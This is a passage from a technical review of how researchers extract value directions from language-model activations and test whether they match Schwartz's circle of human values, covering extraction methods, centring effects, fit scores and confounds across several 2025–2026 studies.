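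In *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026), Yeste and Rosso tested a hierarchy in which a classifier first decided whether a sentence expressed any value, then identified the values in the sentences that passed. This was no better than predicting the 19 values directly, because the second step could not recover sentences that the first had wrongly rejected. The hierarchy only separated sentences with values from sentences without them, so the result doesn't count against Schwartz's four groups.

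Researchers can also build a hierarchy into an embedding model, as the ValueFlow framework does for values from several theories. Such a model may be useful for sorting texts, but if it was trained to produce a tree, finding that tree in its embeddings is not evidence that values are organised that way. The same caution applies to studies of activations when the texts or labels come from the theory being tested.

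Even describing the circle in a prompt can change the labels. Yeste and Rosso asked Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger language model, to label the test sentences, once with only the definitions of the values and once with an added explanation that neighbours are compatible and opposites usually conflict. With the explanation, the measure of incoherence fell from .576 to .563 and macro-F1 from .243 to .240, so the labels fitted the circle better without becoming more accurate. *Value Faces* runs the same risk, because its labelling model knew which theory it was applying.

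## How value directions are extracted from a model's activations and compared with a theory

Questionnaires and labels only cover what a model writes. To study how it represents values internally, researchers extract a vector for each value and compare the cosines between these vectors with a theory. Three recent studies do this for Schwartz's values: *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025), *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) and *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026). Their methods differ at almost every step, and some of their choices can make two values look similar or opposed regardless of how the model represents them.

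### Contrasting texts

Every method needs texts that express a value and counterparts that don't.

Abootorabi and colleagues paired texts that express a value with value-neutral counterparts. Most of their texts come from arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with values. The researchers turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used its supporting premise as the answer that expresses the value. Google's model Gemma 4 then wrote a neutral answer of similar length, for instance by doubting that a policy is affordable or by pointing out side effects. Of 100 neutral answers checked, 89 were valid. Most of the other 11 still expressed the value or differed too little from the original.

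Many of these neutral answers are objections, so the pairs also contrast support with criticism. They also contrast human writing with machine writing. Both differences should be similar across values, and if so, subtracting the average vector later removes most of their effect.

Jin and colleagues used counterparts that express the opposite value. GPT-4o wrote short texts in which people act on a value, then rewrote each one so that the people act against it, changing as little else as possible. This controls the context well, but it can also build into the texts the conflict that the researchers want to test.

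Suppose a model's average activations for texts about security, stimulation and no value at all are three vectors s, t and n, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Subtracting the neutral average from the other two gives the value vectors s - n and t - n, which have a cosine of .5. Subtracting the security and stimulation averages from each other instead gives s - t and t - s, which have a cosine of -1, even though the model is the same. Real comparison texts probably fall somewhere between neutral and opposite. In Jin and colleagues' data for security, the words typical of the opposite texts included "freely" and "unpredictability", which would suit self-direction or stimulation.

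Han and colleagues had a model answer 26,334 questions that people had put to chatbots, once with no mention of values and once with an instruction to prioritise a given value. They then sorted the answers by whether GPT-4o-mini judged them to express the value. The resulting *intrinsic* and *prompted* vectors come from text the model produced itself, so they are closer to its behaviour than vectors from text it only reads. However, the question largely determines which values come up. For example, one answer that counted as expressing achievement was a reply to someone who wanted a higher salary. A vector for achievement may therefore partly separate career questions from other questions.

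Sorting can also centre the vectors to some degree. If every answer expressed exactly one of ten equally common values, the counterparts for security would be the answers that express the other nine. With m for the average activation of the security answers and M for the average over all ten values, the vector would be

m - (10M - m)/9 = (10/9)(m - M)

This vector differs from the centred vector only in length. The effect is weaker with real answers, which express several values or none, but these vectors may still look more opposed to each other than vectors from neutral counterparts, even before anyone subtracts an average.

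### From texts to a vector

The simplest value vector is the *difference of means*. If a⁺ stands for the activations of the N⁺ texts that express the value, and a⁻ for those of the N⁻ texts that don't, then

v = (1/N⁺) Σ a⁺ - (1/N⁻) Σ a⁻

Han and colleagues use this method, after averaging each answer's activations over all its tokens, the pieces into which the model splits text.

Jin and colleagues instead train a linear classifier, which estimates the probability that a text with activation a expresses the value:

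P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(w · a + b))), v = w / |w|

Training finds the list of numbers w and the constant b that best separate the two kinds of text. The boundary between the two kinds is a flat surface, and w is its *normal*, the direction at right angles to it.

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose the averages of the two kinds of text differ by (1, 1), which is the difference-of-means direction. Within each kind, the first number has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has a standard deviation of 2. If the two numbers are independent and normally distributed, the best classifier divides each difference by that number's variance. This gives (1, .25), with less weight on the second number because it is a less reliable sign of the value. The cosine between the two directions is .86. When each activation has thousands of numbers, many different classifiers can separate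 a few hundred texts perfectly, so w also depends partly on details of the training.

To check that a vector affects a model's output, researchers add it to the activations while the model runs, which is called *steering*. Han and colleagues compared the two methods by steering Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model from Alibaba. They found that a direction that identifies a value well is not necessarily the one that most affects the model's answers. The classifiers recognised values almost perfectly, but steering with their directions raised scores on Schwartz's questionnaire by 1.72 points, compared with 2.41 for the difference of means.

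Abootorabi and colleagues compare seven steering methods, including two further ways of finding a direction. One uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called *features*, and ideally each has a single meaning. They subtract the feature strengths of the neutral answers from those of the answers that express the value. They also drop rare features and features that appear in both kinds of answer, which should remove some of the topic that the answers share.

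The other way is to start with a vector and adjust it until adding it to the model's activations makes the model more likely to choose the value-aligned answer and less likely to choose the neutral one. The result can be any direction that changes the answer, even one the model doesn't use to represent the value. Abootorabi and colleagues call such methods *behaviour-centric*, and call those that start from activation differences *distribution-driven*.

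Some steering methods rotate activations or move them along a curve, so they have no single vector to compare. For every method, Abootorabi and colleagues therefore define the value vector as the average change it makes to the activations:

v = average of (steered activation - original activation)

Han and colleagues combine the intrinsic and prompted vectors for each value into a *shared axis*, the direction the two vectors have most in common. If the vectors are equally long, the axis lies halfway between them. The calculation doesn't determine which end of the axis is positive, so researchers have to orient it to match the vectors, or a value could land on the wrong side of the circle.

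### Choosing a layer

Each layer has its own table of similarities. Abootorabi and colleagues choose the layer where the two kinds of text are easiest to separate (layer 15 in their main model). Han and colleagues choose the layer where steering raises questionnaire scores most, on average, across ten strengths. Jin and colleagues show the cosines for layer 15 of Llama-2-7B and those for the other layers in an appendix.

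These criteria can favour different layers. One layer may separate the values clearly because it represents the meaning of the text, while a later layer has more influence on the answer. Classifier accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide to what a model represents, but steering is better for finding what affects its behaviour.

### The cosine table and the theory matrix

Abootorabi and colleagues use 20 values, the 19 in Schwartz's refined theory plus objectivity, which they count as a fourth kind of universalism. They subtract the average of all the value vectors from each one, scale the results to length 1 and compute the cosine for each of the 190 pairs. With 20 values, subtracting the average is enough on its own to bring the mean cosine to about -.05, if the centred vectors are equally long.

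The theory matrix T places the 20 values at equal intervals of 18 degrees and predicts a similarity for each pair:

T = cos(steps × 18°)

Here "steps" is the number of positions between two values, counted the shorter way around the circle.

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | .95 | .81 | .59 | .31 | 0 | -.31 | -.59 | -.81 | -.95 | -1 |

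The equal spacing in T is stricter than Schwartz's theory. T also uses the older order, with universalism next to self-direction and benevolence next to humility. Schwartz and Cieciuch found universalism and benevolence the other way round in their 49 cultural groups. In T, the dependability part of benevolence is six steps from self-direction of thought, with a predicted similarity of -.31. In the newer order, if objectivity moves with the rest of universalism, dependability and self-direction of thought are at most two steps apart, with a predicted similarity of at least .81. A model that arranged values exactly as people's ratings do would therefore lose points when compared with T.

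### Four values worked through

In an invented example with one value from each quadrant and three numbers per vector, the average of the four vectors is (0, 0, 5).

| Value | Vector | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | (3, 2, 5) | (3, 2, 0) |
| Dominance | (0, 1, 5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Conformity to rules | (-3, 1, 5) | (-3, 1, 0) |
| Caring | (0, -4, 5) | (0, -4, 0) |

The third number could represent something that all the value texts share, such as human authorship. The pairs have these similarities:

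| Pair | Steps | T | Cosine before centring | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation, dominance | 3 | .59 | .86 | .55 |
| Conformity, caring | 4 | .31 | .55 | -.32 |
| Dominance, conformity | 6 | -.31 | .86 | .32 |
| Stimulation, caring | 7 | -.59 | .43 | -.55 |
| Stimulation, conformity | 9 | -.95 | .49 | -.61 |
| Dominance, caring | 10 | -1 | .64 | -1 |

Abootorabi and colleagues use four scores to compare such a table with the theory. The *rank correlation* measures only whether the pairs come in the predicted order. It is .94 after centring, because only two pairs next to each other in the ranking have swapped places. The *linear correlation*, which also takes the sizes into account, is .78. Their p-values for these correlations treat the pairs as independent, which they are not.

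Their third score tests the nested groups. Each pair of values gets a distance of 1 if both belong to the same narrow family, 2 if they share only a higher-order group, 5 if they have no clear relation and 10 if their groups are opposed. The score is the rank correlation between the cosines and these distances, with the sign reversed. In the example, four pairs have a distance of 5 and two have a distance of 10. The two opposed pairs have the lowest cosines, so the score is .83, the highest possible with this many ties. Only the order of the four distances matters, so replacing 5 and 10 with 3 and 4 would not change the score. Circular data also score well on this test, as they do against the quadrant matrix.

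The fourth score is the mean cosine of pairs from the same family minus the mean cosine of pairs from opposing groups. In the example, the opposing pairs average -.81, but no two values come from the same family. If two kinds of benevolence had a cosine of .60, the score would be .60 − (−.81) = 1.41. A high score shows that opposing groups are far apart, but it doesn't show that the values between them are in the right order.

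Without centring, the rank correlation in the example would be only .37. Centring changes it mainly by turning dominance and caring from the third most similar pair into exact opposites. The dominance vector is close to the average, so subtracting the average leaves a vector of length 1, compared with 4 for caring. Scaling then gives this short vector the same weight as the others, even though a little noise could change its direction. Studies could guard against this by reporting the lengths of the centred vectors.

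Han and colleagues compare maps instead of tables. They use principal component analysis to reduce the ten shared axes to two dimensions, then use *Procrustes* analysis to rotate and rescale the map so that the values are as close as possible to their positions on Schwartz's circle. The score, R², is 1 minus the share of squared distance that remains. It is about .81 in the small case.

Even random directions fit the theory fairly well after the rotation. In Han and colleagues' tests, random directions had an R² of .53 to .56 for the four higher-order groups and .23 to .25 for the ten values. The R² for a model's value directions therefore has to be higher than these figures, rather than just above zero, to support the theory.

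### Stronger tests for trees and circles

Similarity scores don't test whether a model represents a broad concept and its narrower kinds as a hierarchy. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) derived a prediction about this in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. Moving from "animal" to "mammal" should make a representation more specific without making it more or less about animals. The difference between the two vectors should therefore be at right angles to the vector for "animal":

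animal · (mammal - animal) = 0

Vector lengths matter here, so researchers can't first scale them all to 1. Park and colleagues also measured the angles after rescaling the space to allow for correlations between its dimensions. They found the predicted right angles for hundreds of concepts from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy.

Suppose the vector for conservation is (3, 0). If security is (3, 2), the difference between them is (0, 2), and its dot product with conservation is 0, as predicted. If security is (2, 2), the difference is (-1, 2) and the dot product is -3. Researchers would need separate texts for conservation as a whole, because if they averaged the vectors for its narrower values, the dot products would automatically average zero.

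Another of Park and colleagues' predictions would distinguish a tree from a circle. The difference between two narrower concepts in the same group should be at right angles to the difference between that group and any other. It follows that security minus conformity should be at right angles to self-enhancement minus self-transcendence. On an evenly spaced circle of eight values, however, security is on the side nearer power and conformity is on the side nearer benevolence, so the two differences point in the same direction. The cosine between them should therefore be 0 if the values form a tree and 1 if they form this circle. A result near 0 would be strong evidence against the circle, but it would not prove that there is a tree, because unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles.

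Park and colleagues' method needs some adaptation before it can be applied to value vectors. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that their result concerns the unembedding layer, which converts a model's final activation into scores for possible next tokens. The 2026 paper instead examines hierarchies in earlier layers, where researchers usually extract value vectors. Park and colleagues' method also requires a single token for each concept, which rules out names that a model splits into several tokens, as it probably does with "self-direction".

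Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) developed a test for features that are themselves circular. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, they found that language models represent the days of the week as points on a ring. Their test has three parts:

1. Find a group of similar directions in a sparse autoencoder, and keep only the part of each activation that these directions account for.
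2. Check that the resulting points do not split into two independent numbers, or into separate features that rarely occur together.
3. Move an activation to another place on the ring, and check that the model's answer to a question such as which day comes two days after Monday changes accordingly.

Ten value vectors in circular order would not be enough to pass this test. Each vector is an average over many texts, and a ring of averages doesn't show where the individual texts lie. The word "Monday" names exactly one day, so it has one place on the ring of days. But a text may express a value strongly, weakly or not at all, and it may express two opposite values at once, which could put it in the middle. The value vectors could therefore follow Schwartz's order without forming a circular feature. A circular feature would require individual texts to lie around an empty centre. Rotating an activation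 by 90 degrees should also change an answer that favours openness into one that favours a neighbouring group, such as self-enhancement.

No one seems to have applied either test to values. Abootorabi and colleagues cite Park's work as background, and Jin and colleagues mention Engels's finding as a possible limitation of their method, but neither group runs the tests.

### Other explanations for a circle

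Even a good score can come from the texts rather than from the model's values. Many of the arguments in Abootorabi and colleagues' data have several value labels. Suppose two unrelated values share half their texts, and the average activations for the shared texts, the first value's other texts and the second value's other texts all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The overall averages for the two values then have a cosine of .5, because half of each comes from the shared texts. Annotators probably label the same argument with neighbouring values more often than with opposite ones, which would produce part of the circle.

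When the researchers repeated the analysis on a set that favoured texts with a single label, the fit became weaker for several methods but did not disappear. Only about half of the texts in this set had a single label, because some values had too few such texts. A stricter control would compare each pair of values using only texts that are not labelled with both.

Topic words cause another problem. When Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4o for texts with and without the value of security, without matching the contexts, it often wrote about digital security specifically. Of the 25 most frequent words in each kind of text, 22 did not appear in the other list, and the texts about security often contained "online", "digital" and "financial". With matched contexts, the number fell to eight, mostly words about the value itself, such as "safe".

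However, some of the computing sense may remain. Jin and colleagues also looked up which tokens each vector makes more likely near the end of Llama-3-8B. For security, these included "Installing" and "/security", a form typical of web addresses or file paths. For universalism, they included several forms of "universal", which relates more to the value's name than to its content. Most of the tokens fit the intended values, but two vectors could be similar partly because their values have similar names.

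Abootorabi and colleagues had a model paraphrase all their questions and answers, then extracted the vectors again, which tests whether the result depends on the wording. Paraphrasing doesn't remove the topic, because a paraphrased argument about protecting forests is still about forests. Han and colleagues' English vectors also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, so they capture more than English vocabulary, but translation doesn't remove the topic either. Matched contexts like those of Jin and colleagues control for topic better.

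Models trained on text about Schwartz's theory wrote or judged many of the texts. GPT-4o's version of each value's opposite may therefore reflect the theory. The prompt for Han and colleagues' judge model describes it as an expert on Schwartz, though it covers only one value at a time. Han and colleagues compared the labels with human judgments, but agreement on single labels can't rule out a small bias that affects particular pairs of values. A better control would use labels from people who don't know the theory, or at least a prompt that doesn't name it.

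The training data of the models under study probably also includes the theory. The data may contain statements that security conflicts with stimulation, and ordinary writing about values will contain similar patterns. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the hierarchical arrangement of concepts to which words appear together in text. If that also holds for values, a model could acquire the circular arrangement of values without having priorities of its own.

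One control would be to build a second table from how often value words occur together in a large body of text, then check whether the activations predict anything that this table does not. Researchers could also look at where people's ratings differ from the textbook theory. If a model's table fits the older order of benevolence and universalism better than the order in people's ratings, that would suggest the model learned the theory rather than the pattern in human priorities.

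Researchers who search enough layers can find a circle by chance. If 30 layers gave unrelated results, the chance that at least one would reach p < .05 by luck is 1 - .95³⁰, or 79%. The real figure is lower because neighbouring layers are similar. Abootorabi and colleagues and Han and colleagues avoid the most direct form of this problem by choosing layers using separability or steering strength, neither of which depends on how the values relate to one another. A study that chooses the layer with the best circle should use a permutation test that repeats this choice for every shuffle of the value names, so that the real and shuffled results come from searches over the same number of layers.

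## What the arrangement of value directions inside models looks like

All three studies that extract directions for Schwartz's values find that values from the same quadrant tend to have similar vectors. There is weaker evidence that opposite values point in different directions and that the vectors follow the exact order of values around the circle.

### Similar neighbours and some similar opposites

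Jin and colleagues computed the cosines between ten value vectors in Llama-2-7B-chat, an instruction-tuned model from Meta. At layer 15, values from the same quadrant had similar vectors. The five growth values (universalism, benevolence, self-direction, stimulation and hedonism) also had similar vectors. They belong to three quadrants but lie next to one another on the circle.

However, some opposing values also had similar directions, most clearly security and self-direction. This is surprising because the counterpart texts for security often contained words that suit self-direction, which should have made the two directions less similar.

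The similarity may come from something all ten vectors share. In every pair of texts, one text promotes a value and the other resists it, so each vector may partly represent the general difference between acceptance and resistance. For example, if the vectors for security and self-direction were (1, 2) and (-1, 2), with the first number representing the value and the second representing acceptance, their cosine would be .6 even though their first numbers are opposites. If the average of all ten vectors were (0, 2), subtracting it from both would change the cosine to -1. Jin and colleagues do not mention subtracting an average, so their result doesn't rule out an opposition masked by a shared component.

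The paper presents the cosines as a heat map but gives no score for how well they fit the theory or comparison with chance. It concludes that the model has "some understanding" of how values relate but does not replicate the human value system.

### What prompted and unprompted answers share

Han and colleagues tested the fit numerically. For each of the ten values, they used the shared axis, the direction common to answers written with and without an instruction to prioritise that value. In Qwen2.5-7B, two dimensions captured 72.5% of the variance among the ten axes. Ten unrelated directions would give about 22%, so the axes lie much closer to a plane than chance would produce. Such a flat arrangement could be a circle or four clusters on two crossed lines.

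The researchers then rotated and rescaled the map to fit Schwartz's circle as closely as possible. They compared the fit (R²) with the fit of random directions and with the fit after shuffling the names of the values:

| Model | Level | Shared axes | Random directions | Shuffled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Four groups | .707 | .558 | .556 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Four groups | .595 | .532 | .464 |
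| Llama-3.1-8B | Four groups | .643 | .532 | .472 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ten values | .294 | .231 | .170 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ten values | .244 | .239 | .167 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ten values | .254 | .247 | .165 |

With only four groups, even a random order can score fairly well. There are only three ways to order four groups around a circle, not counting rotations and mirror images. If a model's groups formed a perfect square, the right order would score 1 and each of the two wrong orders .25, so a random order would average .5. The models' scores of about .6 to .7 are only moderately better. For the smallest model, the 95% confidence interval (.435 to .721) includes both baselines.

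For the ten values, all three models clearly beat shuffled names, but only Qwen2.5-7B clearly beats random directions. This gap between the baselines is odd, because the names attached to random directions are also arbitrary, so random directions should do no better than shuffled names. Until someone explains the gap, the safest reading is that Qwen2.5-7B shows some of the finer order and the other two models may not.

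Han and colleagues also mapped the *difference axes*, which capture how prompted and unprompted expression of the same value differ. These showed no circle, and two dimensions captured less of their variance, probably because prompting changes the activations in much the same way for every value. When the researchers subtracted each unprompted vector from its prompted counterpart, the ten differences had an average pairwise cosine of .476. What remains after removing that common part may be mostly noise. The evidence for the difference axes is weaker than the evidence for the shared axes because it is a plot without a fit score.

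### Twenty values and seven methods

Abootorabi and colleagues ran the most detailed test. Their dataset has 26,428 contrasts for 20 values, but they used only 200 per value to build and evaluate the vectors. They mainly tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows the rank correlation between the measured cosines and the circle's predictions. The last column shows the base model's score for nested groups.

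| How the vectors were made | Circle, base | Circle, instruction-tuned | Groups, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | .22 | .13 | .21 |
| *From activation differences* | | | |
| Sparse autoencoder | .51 | .33 | .39 |
| Difference of means | .46 | .24 | .34 |
| Rotation towards the difference of means | .40 | .20 | .27 |
| Movement along a curve | .27 | .21 | .30 |
| *Optimised for behaviour* | | | |
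| Trained on preferences between answers | .12 | -.01 | .11 |
| Trained on the probability of answers | .11 | .06 | .05 |
| Estimated from one training step | .03 | -.06 | .00 |

The raw activations, averaged over the value-aligned answers without subtracting neutral ones, already show a weak version of the predicted pattern. The methods based on activation differences strengthen it, while the vectors optimised for behaviour score close to zero. The same division appears in Llama-3.1-8B, although the difference of means scores highest in that model (.50) and the sparse autoencoder scores .42.

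The best linear correlation in Qwen3.5-9B is also .51, so the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the cosines. The predictions use the older order of benevolence and universalism, but this can't explain most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation, because a perfect circle in the newer order would still correlate with the predictions at about .78.

Abootorabi and colleagues report a p-value below one in ten trillion for the best score, but their calculation wrongly treats the 190 pairs as independent. A rough alternative is to shuffle the names on a perfect circle of 20 values and correlate the result with the original. A correlation of .51 comes up less than once in a thousand shuffles, and one of .22 about twice in a hundred. The best score of .51 is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the .22 for raw activations is weaker evidence than its reported p-value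 of .002 implies.

The comparison with raw activations has another problem. In the raw activations, the mean cosine for values from the same family is only .0009 higher than for opposing values, compared with .40 higher in the sparse autoencoder. A gap this small is what one would expect if the raw activations had not been centred, because their averages would then all point in almost the same direction. The researchers say they computed the same measures for both, which should include centring, but the small gap suggests otherwise. If they didn't centre the raw activations, some of the improvement from .22 to .51 may come from centring rather than from the extraction method.

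Abootorabi and colleagues think the optimised vectors score low because training finds shortcuts that have little to do with the meaning of the value, but the vectors might instead be unstable. If two training runs for security gave unrelated directions, their cosines with other values would be close to random, and the table would not reflect how the model organises values. Training two vectors for each value on different texts and comparing them would show which explanation is right.

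### Circle or groups?

The best method scores .51 for the circle and .39 for the nested groups. The higher score alone doesn't show that the circle is the better description, because the two scores use different scales of prediction and the predictions overlap.

If border values such as hedonism count as members of both neighbouring groups, the circle's predictions and the groups' predictions have a rank correlation of about .79 over the 190 pairs. The cosines correlate at .51 with the circle's predictions, so if they matched the groups only because the groups overlap with the circle, their correlation with the groups' predictions would be about .79 × .51 = .40. The actual correlation is .39, so the groups seem to explain nothing here beyond what the circle explains. For the difference of means, the expected correlation is .36 and the actual one is .34.

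This result favours the circle over this particular grouping, but another tree might do better. The researchers' tree gives nearly every pair of values from neighbouring groups the same distance, while a tree with branches of different lengths could vary those distances. Neighbouring values from different groups also probably share some texts, which may favour the circle.

Han and colleagues' four groups fit much better than their ten values, but most of that difference also appears with random directions, so it is poor evidence for groups over a circle.

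### New samples, new wording and fewer shared texts

Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the extraction with three other sets of texts. These are the rank correlations with the circle for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B:

| Method | Original | New sample | Paraphrased | Half single-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | .22 | .21 | .24 | .12 |
| Sparse autoencoder | .51 | .45 | .44 | .31 |
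| Difference of means | .46 | .44 | .46 | .32 |
| Rotation | .40 | .41 | .43 | .36 |
| Movement along a curve | .27 | .30 | .43 | .26 |

The fit holds with a new sample and with paraphrased texts, but the sparse autoencoder's lead shrinks with the new sample and disappears with the paraphrased texts, where the difference of means scores slightly higher. The researchers describe the new sample as 200 new examples per value with no overlap, but their dataset contains only 296 examples for hedonism and 336 for avoiding upsetting others. Unless they wrote new examples, the second sample for those two values must have been smaller or partly reused.

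The last column, which shows the results when fewer texts carry several labels, matters more. The three strongest methods fall to between .31 and .36. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same three score between .34 and .44. Shared texts may therefore have produced part of the original fit. The researchers point out that the score for raw activations also fell, and take this as a sign that the change in the sample was partly responsible. But raw averages for two values would also become less similar if the values shared fewer texts, so the fall is equally consistent with the shared-text explanation, which the researchers want to exclude.

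Since the other half of this set still had several labels, some of the remaining fit could have the same cause.

### Moral foundations

A test of a second theory avoids this problem. Abootorabi and colleagues used a revised version of moral foundations theory, which has six foundations because it divides fairness into equality and proportionality. They took Reddit posts for which at least three trained annotators had agreed on a single foundation, and turned them into 200 contrasts per foundation. No post counted for two foundations, so shared texts could not make the vectors similar.

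The theory puts care and equality in the individualising family and the other four foundations in the binding family. For each method, the researchers subtracted the mean cosine between families from the mean cosine within them:

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | .001 | .002 |
| Difference of means | .097 | .104 |
| Rotation | .093 | .091 |
| Sparse autoencoder | .089 | .092 |
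| Movement along a curve | .050 | .038 |
| Three behaviour-optimised methods | -.029 to .011 | -.028 to .027 |

The methods fall into the same two groups as before, so the result is less likely to depend on Schwartz's theory or on one set of arguments. The check is weaker evidence for the two families, because there are only 15 ways to split six foundations into a pair and a group of four. Even if the predicted split gave the largest gap, the chance of that happening by luck would be 1 in 15. The check also doesn't test for a circle, because moral foundations theory doesn't predict one.

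### Larger models

The fit improves with model size. These scores use the difference of means in base models, with size given in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training:

| Family | Smallest to largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B: .25; 2B: .34; 4B: .41; 9B: .46 |
| Gemma-3 | 1B: .13; 4B: .30; 12B: .41 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B: .24; 14B: .31; 32B: .33 |

Both Qwen families show the same rise with rotation. There is no steady rise with raw activations or in the available results for vectors trained on preferences.

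Size matters less when comparing models from different families. Qwen3.5-2B scores about as well as Qwen2.5-32B, which has 16 times as many parameters. Gemma-4-31B, one of the strongest open models in the comparison, scores .38, below Qwen3.5-4B. Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that high performance on other tasks does not imply a human-like arrangement of values.

Small differences in this comparison mean little. The researchers report .37 for Llama-3.1-8B here and .50 in their comparison of methods, although they used the difference of means both times. They do not explain the gap, which is larger than the improvement from Qwen3.5-2B to Qwen3.5-9B. The rise within each family is more credible because it recurs in three families.

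Larger models may represent the relations between values more accurately. They might also separate value-aligned texts from neutral ones more cleanly, which would make each vector less noisy and raise the score even if the underlying arrangement stayed the same. Extracting the vectors from larger samples of text would help distinguish these explanations. If noise is the reason, the small models' scores should approach those of the larger models as the samples grow.

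### Before and after instruction tuning

In Qwen3.5-9B, the value directions found by every method fit the circle less well after instruction tuning. The best score falls from .51 to .33, and the score for the difference-of-means method falls from .46 to .24. Abootorabi and colleagues call this "value geometry drift" and suggest that instruction tuning does not fully preserve the structure the model learned from text.

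For the sparse autoencoder, however, the gap between values from the same family and values from opposing groups hardly changes (.395 before and .393 after). Opposing groups stay about as far apart, but the order of the pairs in between matches the theory less closely. With the difference of means, the gap shrinks from .39 to .26.

Developers train assistants to be helpful, follow instructions and refuse some requests. This training could bring values that conflict for people closer together in the model. For example, following rules and caring for others may both become part of giving a good answer. Instruction tuning could also change how a model processes the multiple-choice format used in the extraction, without changing how it relates values to each other.

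The comparison covers only one pair of models, so it doesn't establish a general effect of instruction tuning. Han and colleagues and Jin and colleagues mapped value directions in instruction-tuned models, which still showed some grouping by quadrant. Neither team compared the arrangement with that in the corresponding base models, so we don't know whether the grouping was stronger before tuning.

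### The model's priorities or the meaning of words?

Value vectors arranged in a circle would not show which values a model prioritises. Like the invented raters Anna and Ben, two models could have different priorities but represent the same conflict between security and stimulation. For example, one might usually recommend safety and the other adventure.

The conflicts in the table also may not occur in the model's own choices. The model might have learned from text which value words have similar meanings, or which goals people tend to pursue together and which get in each other's way. Either kind of knowledge could produce a circle, even in a model with no stable priorities.

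The wording of questionnaire items can be enough to predict which answers will correlate most strongly. Among the German students whose answers Knoppen and Saris analysed, the item about being in charge correlated more strongly with the item about making the decisions than with either achievement item. Someone who had never seen the answers could have guessed this, because being in charge and making the decisions are nearly the same thing. A program that compares the wording of items could make this kind of guess for every pair in a questionnaire.

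If such predictions reproduced the whole circle, finding a circle in a model would be weak evidence of its priorities, because the wording alone could explain it. The evidence for the human circle would also be weaker, because survey respondents read the same words. They would then rate neighbouring values similarly partly because the items are worded alike, rather than because they find that pursuing one goal helps with another.

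But if the predictions succeeded, word meaning might not be the only reason. People write about what they care about, so someone who values tradition may mention family, faith and obedience on the same page. A program trained on such pages could predict survey answers because the text reflects which values go together in people's lives. Similarity in language and similarity in motivation would then have a common cause.

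Human data also vary between countries in ways that the items' meaning alone cannot explain. A prediction based on the items' text should be much the same in every country, since each uses a translation of the same items. Yet Strack and Dobewall found a clear contrast between growth and protection in Austria but a faint one in Turkey. Differences in translation or response style might account for some of this gap.

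Several findings suggest that the circle in language models reflects learned knowledge about values more than the models' own priorities. The best fit comes from a base model, which developers have not yet trained to behave as an assistant. If that training instilled the priorities behind the circle, instruction tuning should make the circle clearer, but in the one available comparison it becomes less clear. Abootorabi and colleagues extracted their vectors from answers supplied to the model, mostly based on human-written arguments. A model can identify an appeal to tradition in such an argument without giving tradition any weight.

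The shared axes of Han and colleagues come from answers the model wrote itself, which brings them closer to its behaviour. But they are built to keep what the model's unprompted answers have in common with answers it wrote when told to prioritise a value. This common part is more likely to be the value's meaning than the model's own commitment to it, because it also appears when the model is following an instruction. Anything specific to the model's unprompted priorities would appear in the difference axes, where the researchers found no circle. Those axes also capture the general effect of being given an instruction, so the lack of a circle is only mild evidence against a structure of priorities.

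Similar words do not fully explain the arrangement either. Opposites such as obedience and rebellion often appear in the same discussions, so a model that tracked only the topic should place them close together. This could explain why Jin and colleagues found that security and self-direction were similar. But Abootorabi and colleagues found that opposing values are less alike than values from the same family, even after paraphrasing. The model must therefore represent more than the topic, though centring makes it hard to tell whether it represents opposition or just lower similarity.

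A model's knowledge of how values conflict may also be part of how it chooses. Schwartz derives his circle from consequences that are facts about the world, and a model could learn these facts from text. If it then used the same representations when recommending one action over another, this knowledge would shape its own trade-offs. Several of the extracted directions affect a model's answers, which gives this view some support. But behaviour-optimised vectors can steer answers towards a value about as well without forming a circle, so influencing a choice does not require the circular arrangement.

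## Whether changing one value moves the others, in people and in models

In a survey, achievement and power could be correlated because some occupations attract people who value both, even if neither value affects the other. In an experiment, researchers can rule this out by choosing at random whose achievement values they try to raise. The groups should then not differ in occupation, so a later difference in benevolence probably comes from the intervention.

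Schwartz's circle makes a prediction for every value at once. Suppose the ten original values are evenly spaced, effects follow the plain cosine, and someone raises achievement by one unit:

| Steps from achievement | Values | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Achievement | 1 |
| 1 | Hedonism, power | .81 |
| 2 | Stimulation, security | .31 |
| 3 | Self-direction, conformity | -.31 |
| 4 | Universalism, tradition | -.81 |
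| 5 | Benevolence | -1 |

The theory predicts only the steady decline from neighbouring values to opposite ones. If achievement and benevolence were independent factors, raising one would not change the other.

An intervention can also act on several values directly. A speech praising ambition may praise wealth too, and power would then rise even if achievement had no effect on it.

### Pushing students towards one group of values

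Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (2009), ran an experiment of this kind with 175 students at Cardiff University:

1. The students ranked 16 values, four from each of Schwartz's quadrants.
2. They saw an invented average ranking by other Cardiff students, in which the four values of one quadrant took the top four places. They read an explanation of what this showed about the students, then wrote their own. A control group did a memory task instead.
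3. They ranked 16 different values, again four from each quadrant.

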